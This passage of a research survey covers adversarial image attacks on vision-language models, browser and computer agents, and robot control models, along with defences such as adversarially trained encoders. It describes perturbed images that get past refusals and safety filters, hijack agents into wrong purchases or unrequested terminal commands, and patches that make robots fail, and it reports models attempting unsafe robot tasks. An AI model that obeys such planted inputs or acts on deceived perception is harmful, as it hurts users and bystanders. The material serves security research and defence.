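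Their experiment suggests that a language model can sometimes write a correct caption from partly corrupted vectors. But this is poor protection, because Zhang and colleagues completely replaced the main object in two-thirds of their tests on Qwen2.5-VL, at half the budget.

Reasoning about the picture doesn't always help either. In one example from *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), OpenAI's o3 model flagged the centre of an altered picture as uncertain and zoomed in on it, but still gave an answer close to the attacker's target.

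### Altered images and refusals

An altered image can also make a VLM comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) notes that weaknesses inherited from a vision encoder persist even when the language model is well aligned. If safety training relies mostly on text, an attacker can still influence the answer through the visual vectors.

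Schlarmann and colleagues tested LLaVA with 40 harmful requests. It complied with 12 when the accompanying image was unaltered, 24 when the image was perturbed by up to 16/255, and 36 at up to 64/255. A change of 64/255 is a quarter of the brightness range and would be easy to see, but someone trying to get around a model's refusals doesn't need to hide it. Replacing CLIP with a robust encoder reduced the effect, both in these tests and in Malik and colleagues' tests of toxic output.

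Separate safety filters that process images can have the same weakness. Fox and colleagues describe Meta's own test of Llama Guard 3 Vision, which screens conversations containing images. A PGD attack at 8/255 raised the share of harmful content that the model misclassified from 21% to 70%.

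## Can an altered image mislead an agent that uses a browser or computer?

An altered image can mislead an agent that uses a browser or computer. In 2026 tests on open models, attackers who had the model's weights made the agent click on the wrong product about 90% of the time and run a command its user never asked for about 20% of the time. Attacks work much less well on a model from another family. Nobody seems to have published a test of a pixel attack on a current commercial agent that covers every step from the screenshot to the finished action.

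### From a screenshot to a click

An agent of this kind is a VLM connected to a browser or an operating system. It works in a loop:

1. A program takes a screenshot. Many agents also use a screen parser, which draws numbered boxes around buttons, links and pictures and lists them as text. Some run a separate captioning model on each picture and add the captions to the list.
2. The VLM receives the screenshot, the list, the user's request and a record of earlier steps. It writes a reply that names the next action, such as a click on element 21.
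3. Another program extracts the command from the reply and discards the rest.
4. The browser or operating system carries out the command, the screen changes, and the loop starts again.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHijack*, write one turn of the loop as

$$y_t=M(I_t,b,h_t),\qquad a_t=P(y_t),\qquad E_{t+1}=T(E_t,a_t)$$

At each step, the agent's model takes in a screenshot, the task and the history, and writes a reply. A parser extracts an action from the reply, and the computer carries it out. An attacker who controls one picture on a page controls only part of the screenshot. But neither of these later steps uses the picture, so they can't correct a mistake the model makes about it.

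If an agent stores what it perceived, a mistake can also affect it after it leaves the page. *Do Agents Dream of False Memories?* (2026) describes an attack on agents' long-term memory that uses pictures altered with the help of three CLIP encoders.

### Altered pixels and written instructions

An attacker can also write an instruction in the picture, such as an order to buy this item whatever the user wanted. In this form of prompt injection, the encoder reads the words correctly, but the language model wrongly follows them. A pixel perturbation instead makes the encoder produce the wrong vectors, and it adds no words that a person or a text filter could notice.

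Progress against one attack therefore does not necessarily help with the other. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* reports that none of 140 multi-step prompt injections worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Earlier papers had reported success rates of 42% to 98%, mostly on models since retired. The 140 injections followed handwritten templates, so a more determined attacker might do better. Even a model that ignored every instruction on a web page could still mistake one product for another.

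*Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* compares the two kinds of attack in 200 shopping scenarios, each with one cheap and one expensive item. An agent told to buy the cheapest item chose the expensive one 4% of the time when the pictures were unaltered. A "Best Deal" label raised this to 32%, a pop-up to 45%, and an 8/255 pixel perturbation to 82%. The attacker had the model's weights and knew the screenshot's layout when making the perturbation, which is more than most sellers would know.

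### One product photograph

*Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (Wu, Shah and colleagues, 2024) tested agents in VisualWebArena, an environment with a classifieds site, a shop and a forum. The attacker is another user of the site, who can alter one of their own pictures by up to 16/256. The picture usually takes up less than 5% of the screenshot. In each of 200 tasks, the attacker has a goal, such as making the agent add an item to the cart or report the wrong colour.

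The experiments used tasks that a good agent could complete without an attack, and started each one on the page with the altered picture. The success rates therefore don't account for the chance that an agent never sees that picture.

The first attack targeted the captioning model, whose weights were public. Wu and colleagues altered the photograph until the captioner wrote text they had chosen, often an order to the agent in capital letters. This combines the two kinds of attack, because the pixels mislead the captioner and the language model then receives an ordinary written instruction. The second attack, which used no part of the agent, altered the photograph so that four CLIP encoders matched it with a false description.

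| What the GPT-4o agent received | Attack computed on | Attacker's goal reached |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot and captions from the public captioner | The captioner | 31% |
| Screenshot and GPT-4o's own captions | Four CLIP encoders | 19% |
| Screenshot only | Four CLIP encoders | 10% |

In the first row, 92% of the captions carried the attacker's text, but GPT-4o followed it only about a third of the time. An agent using the older GPT-4V reached the attacker's goal in 67% of tasks. Wu and colleagues guess that OpenAI had trained GPT-4o to prioritize its user's instructions over text from other sources. If so, the training helped because this attack reaches the language model as text.

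In the second row, 38% of GPT-4o's own captions matched the false description. A captioner makes the attack easier because it processes the image without the rest of the page and passes on its mistake as text.

### Do extra checks help?

Some agents have a second component that checks the first. An evaluator looks at the finished attempt and can send the agent back to try again. In tree search, the model proposes several actions and a scoring model picks one. Wu and colleagues added each of these to the GPT-4o agent with the public captioner, which had reached the attacker's goal in 31% of tasks:

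| Added component | Component gets a clean caption | Component gets the attacked caption | Only the component is attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | 25% | 36% | 8% |
| Tree search with scoring | 26% | 38% | 8% |

The checks helped only when they had a clean description of the picture. A check that relies on the same altered picture as the agent is not independent. With the attacked caption, the evaluator approved more of the attacker's actions and sometimes directed the agent toward the attacker's goal on its second try. The differences of 5 to 7 points over 200 tasks could partly be due to chance, but both components show the same pattern.

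Wu and colleagues also had GPT-4o caption every picture separately, and used its caption whenever it disagreed with the public captioner's. This cut the captioner attack's success to nearly zero. However, an attacker who expected the check could target GPT-4o's captions instead, and the CLIP attack had already falsified 38% of those. The check also needs an extra GPT-4o call for each picture, and 70% of the pages had more than ten pictures. Telling the agent to trust pictures over text made no difference.

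### A patch that makes the agent write a program

In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) attacked an agent that operates Windows. They changed pixel values by up to 25/255 in part of a wallpaper or a picture in a social media post. The altered part covered between a ninth and a seventh of the screenshot. A wallpaper suits this attack because it stays on the screen all day while the agent takes screenshots, as Scientific American explains.

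The agent used an 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 Vision model. The patch had to make the model write one of two complete programs, 33 or 52 tokens long, which the agent's software would then run. One program was meant to exhaust the computer's memory, and the other opened a pornographic website. An attempt counted as a success only if the model's output matched the program exactly.

A patch computed for one request and one screenshot worked every time on that pair, but never on a new screenshot. Aichberger and colleagues then computed patches over 12 requests and 12 screenshots together, which took 20,000 to 28,000 steps. On 12 new requests and 12 new screenshots, these patches worked every time when the model always chose its most likely next token, and 75% to 90% of the time when it sampled tokens by probability.

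The patches were less reliable when other parts of the set-up changed. With a different screen parser, success ranged from 40% to 98% for the most likely output. When the agent had to open a browser and find the social media site by itself before it came across the patch, success on new screenshots was 67% for the memory program and 42% for the website.

One patch computed jointly on three Llama 3.2 models worked at least 91% of the time on each of them, but never on a fourth model from the same series.

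### Tests from 2026

Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, tested agents on 2,250 tasks across 13 public websites and VisualWebArena. The attacker alters the picture in one listing by up to 16/255 so that the agent clicks on that listing instead of the one it would otherwise choose. This worked 91.9% of the time on page arrangements used to compute the attack. One agent, SeeAct, clicked on the attacker's listing in 90.0% of tasks and completed the purchase or booking in 86.9%.

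Much of this success came from targeting only a small part of the model's reply. The agent's software keeps only the command, so Han and colleagues computed the perturbation for the few tokens that determine it. This cut the average target from 88 tokens to 9.5 and raised the success rate from 70.4% to 91.9%. Although the test is recent, it used older models, including LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL.

Liu and colleagues tested newer open models, including two versions of Qwen3.5, with a harder goal. Their 700-by-500-pixel patch, altered by up to 32/255, had to make the agent enter a terminal command, such as one that copies a private key or stops a service. Across 600 cases, the model produced the attacker's text in 84.5%, the parser accepted it as an action in 47.0%, and the computer's state changed as intended in 20.3%.

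The attack's success varied widely across the five models. Qwen3.5-4B made the attacker's intended change in 55.8% of cases. UI-TARS-1.5 wrote the attacker's text every time but never made the change, because it clicked in the wrong places or repeated actions. A weak agent can thus be safe only because it is bad at using a computer. The attack was probably easier because every ordinary task in the study already required opening a terminal.

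Agents cope much better with accidental disturbances. In *RealGUINoise* (2026), ordinary visual noise in the interface lowered four agents' success rates by 6% to 13% in relative terms. As with CLIP's performance on sketches, this gives little indication of how the agents would perform against a computed perturbation.

### What makes the attack harder on a real website?

An online shop rarely shows the same page twice, so the position and surroundings of an altered picture often change. *Environmental Injection Attacks against GUI Agents in Realistic Dynamic Environments* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier attacks almost always failed after such changes. Liu and colleagues' patch produced the attacker's text in 11 of 12 cases at its original position, but in none of 96 cases at eight positions around it.

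But those attacks were computed for a fixed position or a nearly fixed page. Han and colleagues varied the position and the neighbouring pictures while computing their attack, and it lost only about 2 to 8 points on new arrangements. Aichberger and colleagues' patches also worked on new screenshots when computed on several. An attack therefore takes more computation when layouts change, but it is still possible.

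If every pixel value in a screenshot had the same influence, altering a picture that covers 5% of it would have a twentieth of the effect of altering the whole screenshot with the same budget. By the linear approximation, the attacker would need a budget twenty times as large to compensate. This may be one reason these studies use 8/255 or more when CLIP alone fails at a fraction of 1/255. In Han and colleagues' tests, attacks succeeded 97.4% of the time when the picture covered 10% of the screenshot, 85.3% at 5% and 62.8% at 2%.

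Resizing and compressing images offer little protection. Attackers can compute gradients through the resizing step, as Han and colleagues did. In their tests, JPEG compression at a quality setting of 75 lowered the attack's success rate from 91.9% to 75.2%, and blurring lowered it to 82.5%, although the perturbations had not been designed to survive either. Strong random noise lowered it to 45.7%, but the agent then completed only 58.5% of its ordinary tasks. For ethical reasons, Han and colleagues swapped the pictures in their own browser instead of uploading them, so the effect of a real shop's image processing remains untested.

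An attacker's biggest obstacle is not knowing which model the agent uses. Han and colleagues' attack worked 81% to 94% of the time on close relatives of the model it was computed on, but only 4.5% to 24% on models from other families.

Attacks that change what a model perceives in an image seem to transfer to other models better than attacks that try to trigger an exact command. *Cross-Modal Content Optimization for Steering Web Agent Preferences* (2025) reports that perturbations of 8/255, computed on public CLIP models, changed what GPT-4o perceived 65.8% of the time. In *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, perturbed images made GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose the expensive item 35% to 41% of the time in a simplified, single-step test.

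Newer commercial models still misperceive altered pictures. In August 2026, Jia and colleagues misled five models, including Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and versions of GPT-5.6, about two-thirds of the time. In *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026), perturbations cut the share of unsafe images that Claude Opus 4.8 detected from 65.7% to 1.0%. These tests asked a model about a picture, without a web page around it or an action to take. Their rates probably overstate the risk to agents, since Wu and colleagues' CLIP attack falsified 38% of GPT-4o's captions but achieved the attacker's goal in only 10% of tasks when the agent had just the screenshot.

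The value of a confirmation step depends on what the attacker wants. Aichberger and colleagues suggest a separate checker that receives only the user's request and the proposed action, so that no image can mislead it. It should be able to catch a terminal command when the user asked to change a font, though they didn't test it. It would have more trouble catching a click on the wrong guitar, because judging that click requires looking at the guitars. WebGuard, a tool that rates the risk of each action before the agent takes it, had no effect on Han and colleagues' attack, presumably because clicking on a product is normal for a shopping agent.

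A person who has to approve each purchase could notice the wrong product, but none of these studies tested that. In 265 of Han and colleagues' runs, SeeAct chose the attacker's listing but failed to finish the task. Login requirements stopped 115 of those runs and pop-ups stopped 84, and both would also have stopped a purchase that wasn't under attack.

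## Can an altered image derail a robot?

A patterned patch in a camera's view can make a robot fail at almost every task, at least in simulation and when the attacker has the robot's model or a closely related one. Tests on real robots are few and small. The patches are easy to see, unlike the perturbations that make CLIP fail. However, a patch can be printed and placed on the table, whereas adjusting every pixel requires access to the camera's data.

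### From a camera image to a movement

A vision-language-action model (VLA) runs in a loop like a computer-using agent's, with camera frames instead of screenshots and arm movements instead of clicks. *OpenVLA* (2024) describes an open model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 970,000 recorded robot episodes. Each turn of its loop has five steps:

1. A camera supplies one picture of 224 by 224 pixels.
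2. Two pretrained encoders, SigLIP and DINOv2, each compute a vector for every one of 256 image patches, and the model joins the two vectors for each patch.
3. A projection layer converts the joined vectors for the language model, Llama 2, as in LLaVA.
4. Llama 2 receives them together with an instruction, such as "put eggplant into pot", and writes seven action tokens.
5. A program converts the tokens into a movement of the gripper along three axes, a rotation about three axes, and a command to open or close.

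Each token stands for one of 256 equal intervals, or bins, which cover the middle 98% of the values in the training data. Llama 2's vocabulary had room for only 100 new tokens, so the developers overwrote its 256 least-used tokens. On a consumer graphics card, the loop runs about six times a second.

OpenVLA's encoder weights differ from the public ones because its developers found that the robot performed well only if they kept training the encoders on robot data. As with newer VLMs, this may make perturbations computed on the public versions less useful.

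### One wrong token

Suppose a single step can move the gripper sideways by up to 2 centimetres in either direction, so each bin covers about 0.16 millimetres. The gripper is directly above a cup, so the right token is the one in the middle of the range, which means no sideways movement. If an attack changes it to the neighbouring token, the gripper shifts by 0.16 millimetres and still picks up the cup. Changing it to the last token shifts the gripper by 2 centimetres per step, so after three steps, or half a second, it is 6 centimetres off.

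The next frame shows the gripper hanging beside the cup, with the patch still in view. People recording demonstrations would seldom let that happen, so OpenVLA has few examples of how to recover. It also receives only the current frame (*What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, 2025), so it can't tell from earlier ones that it has just gone wrong.

An attack doesn't have to spoil most frames. If every step carries a chance q of a mistake that the robot can't undo, the robot finishes a task of T steps with probability

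$$(1-q)^T$$

If a robot has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step, its chance of completing 200 steps without one is about 13%. Real mistakes aren't independent, so this is only a rough guide to how quickly they add up.

### Patches computed through the whole model

An ordinary attack on a classifier lowers the probability of the right answer, and any wrong answer will do. For a robot, the wrong answer may be the harmless neighbouring token. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, therefore designed three attacks on OpenVLA around the movement itself. The first pushes each action value towards whichever end of its range is further from the right one. With $p_i(b)$ for the probability of bin b in action dimension i, it minimises

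$$\sum_i\left(\sum_{b=1}^{256}p_i(b)\,\frac{b}{256}-a_i^{\text{far}}\right)^2$$

where $a_i^{\text{far}}$ is the far end of the range on the same scale. The second attack turns the gripper away from its proper direction of travel. The third makes the model output a fixed value, which was zero in the experiments, so that the gripper stops moving along the chosen axis. (The Robot Report mentions a related attack, FreezeVLA, in which one adversarial image freezes the robot's decision-making.)

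The attacker may give the patch any colours at all, so the patch has a limit on its area but no perturbation budget. Wang and colleagues rotated and skewed it at random while computing it, to prepare it for different viewing angles. They tested it in LIBERO, a simulator with four sets of ten tasks, with 50 attempts at each task, and placed it where it hid neither the robot nor the objects. These are the average results for attacks on the gripper's three directions of movement:

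| Patch | Tasks failed | Average error, as a share of the largest possible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | not given |
| Random noise | 28.3% | not given |
| Ordinary classifier attack | 99.5% | 11.4% |
| Furthest value | 100% | 17.9% |
| Wrong direction | 89.7% | 14.5% |
| Fixed value of zero | 100% | not given |

Success fell from 76.5% to zero under two of the attacks. But the ordinary classifier attack did almost as well, so OpenVLA's failures didn't depend on objectives designed for robots. The furthest-value attack caused larger wrong movements, which are more dangerous to anyone near the arm. Wang and colleagues computed these patches on a version of OpenVLA fine-tuned for LIBERO's longest tasks, and the strongest patches also stopped the versions fine-tuned for the other three task sets from completing their tasks.

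### Attacking only the encoder

Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, left out the part of the model that chooses actions. Their attack uses the encoder's weights and the vectors for the words of the instruction. Let $p_i$ be the vector for image patch i without the attack and $p_i'$ the vector with it. Most of the attack consists of raising

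$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{\cos(p_i,\,p_i')/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{\cos(p_i,\,p_j')/\tau}}$$

where τ is a constant. This has the same form as one half of CLIP's training loss, but here the attacker raises it, so that each vector stops matching its own original. A second term changes how similar the image vectors are to the words of the instruction.

Xu and colleagues tested three VLAs in LIBERO, with patches of 50 by 50 pixels, or about 5% of the picture. They computed each patch on the victim's own encoder. The table gives the average share of tasks that failed:

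| Model | No patch | Random-noise patch | Encoder attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 25.3% | 46.7% | 100% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 2.8% | 14.3% | 64.8% |
| π0 | 14.7% | 19.4% | 46.1% |

On OpenVLA, the encoder attack did slightly more damage than two of the attacks that Wang and colleagues computed through the whole model. An attacker can evidently make the robot fail by corrupting its visual vectors, without knowing anything about its arm or action tokens.

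The other two models did better, perhaps because they also use a camera on the robot's wrist. Xu and colleagues suggest that π0 benefited from wrist-camera images throughout its training, whereas OpenVLA-OFT received them only in fine-tuning. The three models differ in many other ways, so this is a guess.

It is less clear how much of the weakness comes from the web-scale encoders and how much from the robot training that followed. Many of the patches look like parts of a robot arm. Wang and colleagues and Xu and colleagues suspect that the models have learned to rely too heavily on how the arm looks, since it is in nearly every training picture. If they are right, the patch works partly because the model mistakes it for a second arm, and that weakness would come from the robot data.

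*TAPDreamer* (2026) offers some evidence that the public encoder matters too. It computes a fixed patch using only a public vision encoder and reports that the patch works against several world action models, which predict both what will happen next and what the robot should do.

### Do patches transfer between robot models?

OpenVLA-OFT, a descendant of OpenVLA, replaces the layer that produced action tokens with a small network that outputs continuous action values directly (*Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, 2025). An attack on token probabilities cannot be applied to such a model, but a patch computed on the original OpenVLA may still corrupt the visual vectors.

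Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, tested this. Their attack moves the visual vectors of OpenVLA as far as possible, draws the language model's attention to the patch, and pulls the patch's vectors towards phrases such as "pick up" and "left". They then used the patch on versions of OpenVLA-OFT without access to their weights. The table gives the share of tasks that succeeded in LIBERO, and the earlier attacks are those of Wang and colleagues, including the classifier attack:

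| Patch | One OFT model for all four task sets | Separate OFT model for each set |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.25% | 97.0% |
| Best earlier attack, simulated data | 41.25% | 60.75% |
| New attack, simulated data | 5.75% | 43.5% |
| Best earlier attack, real-robot data | 65.0% | 84.5% |
| New attack, real-robot data | 40.25% | 61.5% |

Continuous actions gave little protection by themselves. Lu and colleagues computed the simulated patches on a model fine-tuned for the longest tasks. Four of the six earlier attacks also cut the success of the OFT model fine-tuned for those same tasks from 94% to 3% or 4%. The patches lost much of their effect when the task set changed, so shared training data seems to have mattered more than how the robot produces its actions.

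Most of the new attack's strength came from moving the visual vectors. When Lu and colleagues removed that part from the attack on the separate OFT models, using real-robot data, the models' task success rate rose from 61.5% to 85.75%. Removing the attention part or the phrases changed the rate by at most 2 points, which could be chance.

OpenVLA-OFT is still a close relative of OpenVLA. Lu and colleagues consider π0 a much harder target because its underlying model and training data are different. π0 also produces actions differently, using a method called flow matching to refine random numbers over several steps into a short sequence of movements. *DRIFT* (2026) gives this as a likely reason that attacks designed for token-based models don't carry over directly, and its own patch targets the refinement steps. Xu and colleagues measured a 46.1% failure rate on π0, but they had access to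 its encoder, so the result isn't evidence of transfer.

### Computed attack or ordinary brittleness?

Robot models often fail without any attack. *OpenVLA* notes that earlier learned policies coped badly with distracting or unfamiliar objects, and any bright square on the table is a distraction. Testing a random-noise patch of the same size helps to separate the effect of distraction from that of the computed pattern. In tests by Xu and colleagues, the failure rate for OpenVLA rose by 21 points with random noise and by another 53 with the computed pattern. For π0, the increases were about 5 and 27 points. The pattern therefore caused most of the added failures, but comparing it only with the unpatched robot would have exaggerated its effect.

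The effect of the random-noise control varies between studies. Wang and colleagues used the same simulator and the same kind of noise, but found that it raised OpenVLA's failure rate by only 5 points. Placement may explain the difference, since they avoided covering anything important. Lu and colleagues report no results for a random patch, though the 14.3% failure rate in the table above suggests that noise alone would explain little of the damage to OpenVLA-OFT.

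Random noise is also a fairly weak control. If the patches work because they look like a robot arm, an ordinary photograph of an arm might cause some of the same failures, but nobody seems to have tested one. Nobody seems to have compared the patches directly with a moved camera or dimmer lighting either.

### Tests on real arms

Wang et al. and Lu et al. both label some results "physical" although they ran the tests in simulation. The label means they computed the patch from real-robot data.

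Wang and colleagues ran one test on real equipment, a UR10e arm with a fixed webcam. Across 100 trials of grasping, placing and manipulating objects, the patch attack succeeded just over 43% of the time. They report no trials with a random patch on this arm, so some of the robot's failures may not have been caused by the computed pattern. The result makes a physical attack plausible, but the 43% figure is a poor estimate of how effective it is.

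*PASA-KV* (2026) tested patches on a smaller arm, the AgileX Piper, with head and wrist cameras and ten trials per task. Even without an attack, the robot failed all ten trials of one task, putting an object in a drawer and closing the drawer, so the study excluded that task from the comparison. With so few trials, even a drop from eight successes to four could easily be due to chance.

Wrist cameras make attacks harder in practice because a flat patch changes size and shape in the image as the arm moves, and may leave the frame. Xu and colleagues avoided this problem by digitally pasting a separate patch into each camera's image, which an attacker who can only print patches can't do. In *Beyond the Patch*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) instead propose a three-dimensional adversarial object designed to keep working as the viewpoint changes.

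### Robocurve's blurred cameras

In November 2026, news reports described robots that accepted dangerous tasks more often when their cameras were blurred. The reports were based on RoboSpoof, a study by the company Robocurve. Antipov (2026) describes the study in detail in *Одно мутное пятно на камере — и робот с ИИ хватается за нож*, and none of the conditions he describes involved a computed adversarial perturbation.

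The study also didn't test VLAs. It gave five general-purpose models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, control of a real two-armed robot with three cameras. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) reports that in RoboHarm, an earlier Robocurve benchmark, such models steered a similar robot by issuing commands for its grippers or joints. Refusing was the correct response to all five RoboSpoof tasks, which included stabbing an object that turned out to be a baby doll, pouring water into a toaster and serving a drink from a bleach bottle.

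| Camera images | Attempts at the unsafe task |
|---|---|
| Clear | 81 of 300 (27%) |
| Blurred | 263 of 300 (88%) |
| Objects or labels replaced | 291 of 300 (97%) |

In the third condition, Robocurve edited the picture to replace the doll with an apple or put a soft-drink label on the bleach. A model that agrees to cut what looks like an apple has been deceived, so this condition hardly tests its willingness to refuse. The blurred pictures are more worrying, because the models went ahead when they couldn't tell what they were handling. Gemini 4 Argon attempted 45% of the tasks with blurred images, and the other four attempted 97% to 100%. Another AI model judged the attempts, and nobody checked where the objects ended up, so the figures measure the models' decisions, not injuries.

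These results suggest that if an attacker's perturbation made the encoder represent the doll as an apple, the model would probably go ahead, as it did with the replaced pictures. Robocurve's test doesn't cover the hard part, which is producing that error in a commercial model through a real camera.

General-purpose models also misjudge their surroundings without any interference. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) report that Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulated runs. They designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so the rate doesn't apply to everyday use, but a test of adversarial images on such a robot would first need to subtract the errors it makes without them.

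## Can adversarial training repair the encoder, and at what cost?

Adversarial training only partly repairs CLIP's image encoder. Brief fine-tuning on attacked images raises average accuracy under attacks of strength 4/255 from zero to about a third, and training on billions of attacked images raises ImageNet accuracy at the same strength to 60%. Fine-tuning lowers accuracy on unaltered images, sometimes by a lot. Training against attacks from the start seems to lower it much less but require far more computing.

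### Two losses for fine-tuning

TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training) comes from *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*. It keeps CLIP's text encoder fixed and trains the image encoder to classify attacked ImageNet pictures. With x′ for the attacked version of image x, and descriptions $t_1$ to $t_K$ for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the loss is

$$L_{\text{TeCoA}}=\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;-\log\frac{e^{\cos(\phi(x'),\,\psi(t_y))}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{\cos(\phi(x'),\,\psi(t_k))}}$$

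This is ordinary adversarial training with CLIP's text embeddings as the classifier. It raised accuracy under attack by an average of more than 31 points across ImageNet and 15 other datasets.

Schlarmann and colleagues point out that this loss depends only on the 1,000 ImageNet descriptions, so fine-tuning can badly distort an image's similarity to any other text. They also point out that the loss depends only on the embedding's direction. Doubling an embedding's length during training would not change any cosine similarity, but a VLM that uses the embedding without rescaling it would receive values twice as large as those it was trained on.

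Their own method, FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings), uses no text or labels. It keeps a frozen copy of the original encoder, $\phi_{\text{org}}$, and minimises

$$L_{\text{FARE}}=\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\|\phi(x')-\phi_{\text{org}}(x)\|_2^2$$

In FARE, the attack alters a clean picture to move the new encoder's embedding as far as it can from the original encoder's embedding of the clean picture, and training reduces that distance. The clean picture is also within the attack's budget, so a small loss also means that the new encoder embeds clean pictures almost as the original did. FARE can therefore replace CLIP in an existing VLM without retraining the rest of the system.

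A short calculation shows why this also preserves zero-shot classification. Let a be the original embedding and b the new one. The similarity to any text changes by at most the distance between a and b after scaling both to length one. We can split that difference in two:

$$\frac{a}{\|a\|}-\frac{b}{\|b\|}=\frac{a-b}{\|a\|}+b\left(\frac{1}{\|a\|}-\frac{1}{\|b\|}\right)$$

The last term has length $\big|\|b\|-\|a\|\big|/\|a\|$, which is at most $\|a-b\|/\|a\|$. The similarity to any text therefore changes by no more than

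$$\frac{2\,\|a-b\|}{\|a\|}$$

If an embedding of length 10 moves by 0.05, no similarity can change by more than 0.01. A photograph with similarities of 0.27 to "cat" and 0.24 to "dog" would still be labeled "cat", because the gap of 0.03 could shrink by at most 0.02.

Real encoders' embeddings move much further than that. In *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Guan and Zhang (2026) compared FARE's embeddings of attacked images with the original encoder's embeddings of the clean images, all scaled to length one. The average squared distance was 0.194, or a distance of about 0.44. A guarantee for the cat photograph would need a distance below 0.015. The inequality explains the aim of the loss, but the trained encoder's robustness depends on most of the movement being in harmless directions, which only attacks can test.

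The argument for swapping FARE into a VLM is also incomplete, because FARE's loss applies to the embedding that CLIP compares with text, while LLaVA uses the patch vectors, which the loss constrains only indirectly. Experiments therefore have to establish whether the swap works.

### What fine-tuning repairs

Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP's ViT-L/14 for two passes through ImageNet. This took about 0.2% of the computing that CLIP's original training needed. They made two versions with each method, one trained at 2/255 and one at 4/255, and attacked them with the same two versions of APGD that had reduced the original to 0.0%. These are the average accuracies over 13 datasets other than ImageNet:

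| Encoder | Unaltered images | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

At 4/255, FARE loses 12 points of accuracy on unaltered images and gains 32 under attack, while TeCoA loses 19 for about the same gain. TeCoA does better on ImageNet, whose labels it was trained on, scoring 75.2% on unaltered images and 44.3% under attack at 4/255, compared with 70.4% and 33.3% for FARE.

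Accuracy varies widely across the datasets in these averages. Under attacks at 4/255, FARE trained at that budget has 74.4% accuracy on STL-10's everyday objects, but only 12.7% on car models and 2.6% on aircraft models. On unattacked EuroSAT satellite images, its accuracy is 18.3%, compared with CLIP's 62.6%.

PCAM, the two-class cancer test, makes the average misleading. On it, FARE trained at 4/255 scores 50.0% on unaltered images and 50.2% under attack at either budget. An encoder that gave every image the same answer would get these scores, and no attack could lower them. Without PCAM, FARE and TeCoA both average about 31% at 4/255, so FARE loses its half-point lead under attack but keeps its advantage on unaltered images.

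That advantage carries over to LLaVA. Schlarmann and colleagues swapped the encoders in and left the projection layer and language model unchanged:

| Encoder in LLaVA | COCO captions (CIDEr) | At 4/255 | VQAv2 questions | At 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 115.5 | 3.1 | 74.5% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 88.3 | 35.3 | 63.2% | 31.7% |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 109.9 | 31.0 | 71.7% | 23.0% |
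| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 102.4 | 40.9 | 68.3% | 30.5% |

The repaired LLaVA still loses more than half its caption score under attack, but it is much better at resisting attacks that try to make it output an exact sentence. At an attack budget of 4/255, all 150 attempts succeeded with ordinary CLIP, and none succeeded with the TeCoA or FARE encoder trained at 4/255. With the encoders trained at 2/255, five attempts succeeded against TeCoA and three against FARE.

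Attacks succeed again at larger budgets. In a later test with 60 attempts at 16/255, the attacker's sentence appeared 65% of the time with FARE and 27% with TeCoA. TeCoA's lower figure isn't necessarily a strength, because an irrelevant caption counts as a failed attack, and TeCoA's captions under attack often had little to do with the picture even at smaller budgets.

Fine-tuning also makes LLaVA more likely to report objects that aren't there. On POPE, a set of questions about whether a given object is in the picture, its score fell from 84.5 with CLIP to 76.3 with FARE and 72.2 with TeCoA, both trained at 4/255. Accuracy on illustrated science questions fell only from 64.5% to 62.3% with FARE, perhaps because many of those questions depend less on the picture.

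### Captions, web images and better-aimed penalties

Several later methods try to keep more of what CLIP learned from language. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen, 2025) added captions to FARE. A VLM described each ImageNet picture in about 50 words, and the training attack pushed the picture's embedding away from both its original embedding and the caption's. With a ViT-B/16 at 4/255, average accuracy over 16 datasets was 51.6% on unaltered images and 25.8% under AutoAttack, compared with 50.3% and 22.4% for FARE. With class labels instead of captions, the figures were 49.7% and 23.3%, so detailed text seems to help.

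It is less clear which words in the captions matter. The robust average fell to 23.2% when the nouns were removed and to 24.0% when the words were shuffled, but it was still 25.6% when only the nouns were kept. Waseda and colleagues trained each version only once and tested it on 1,000 images per dataset, so differences of about a point are weak evidence about grammar.

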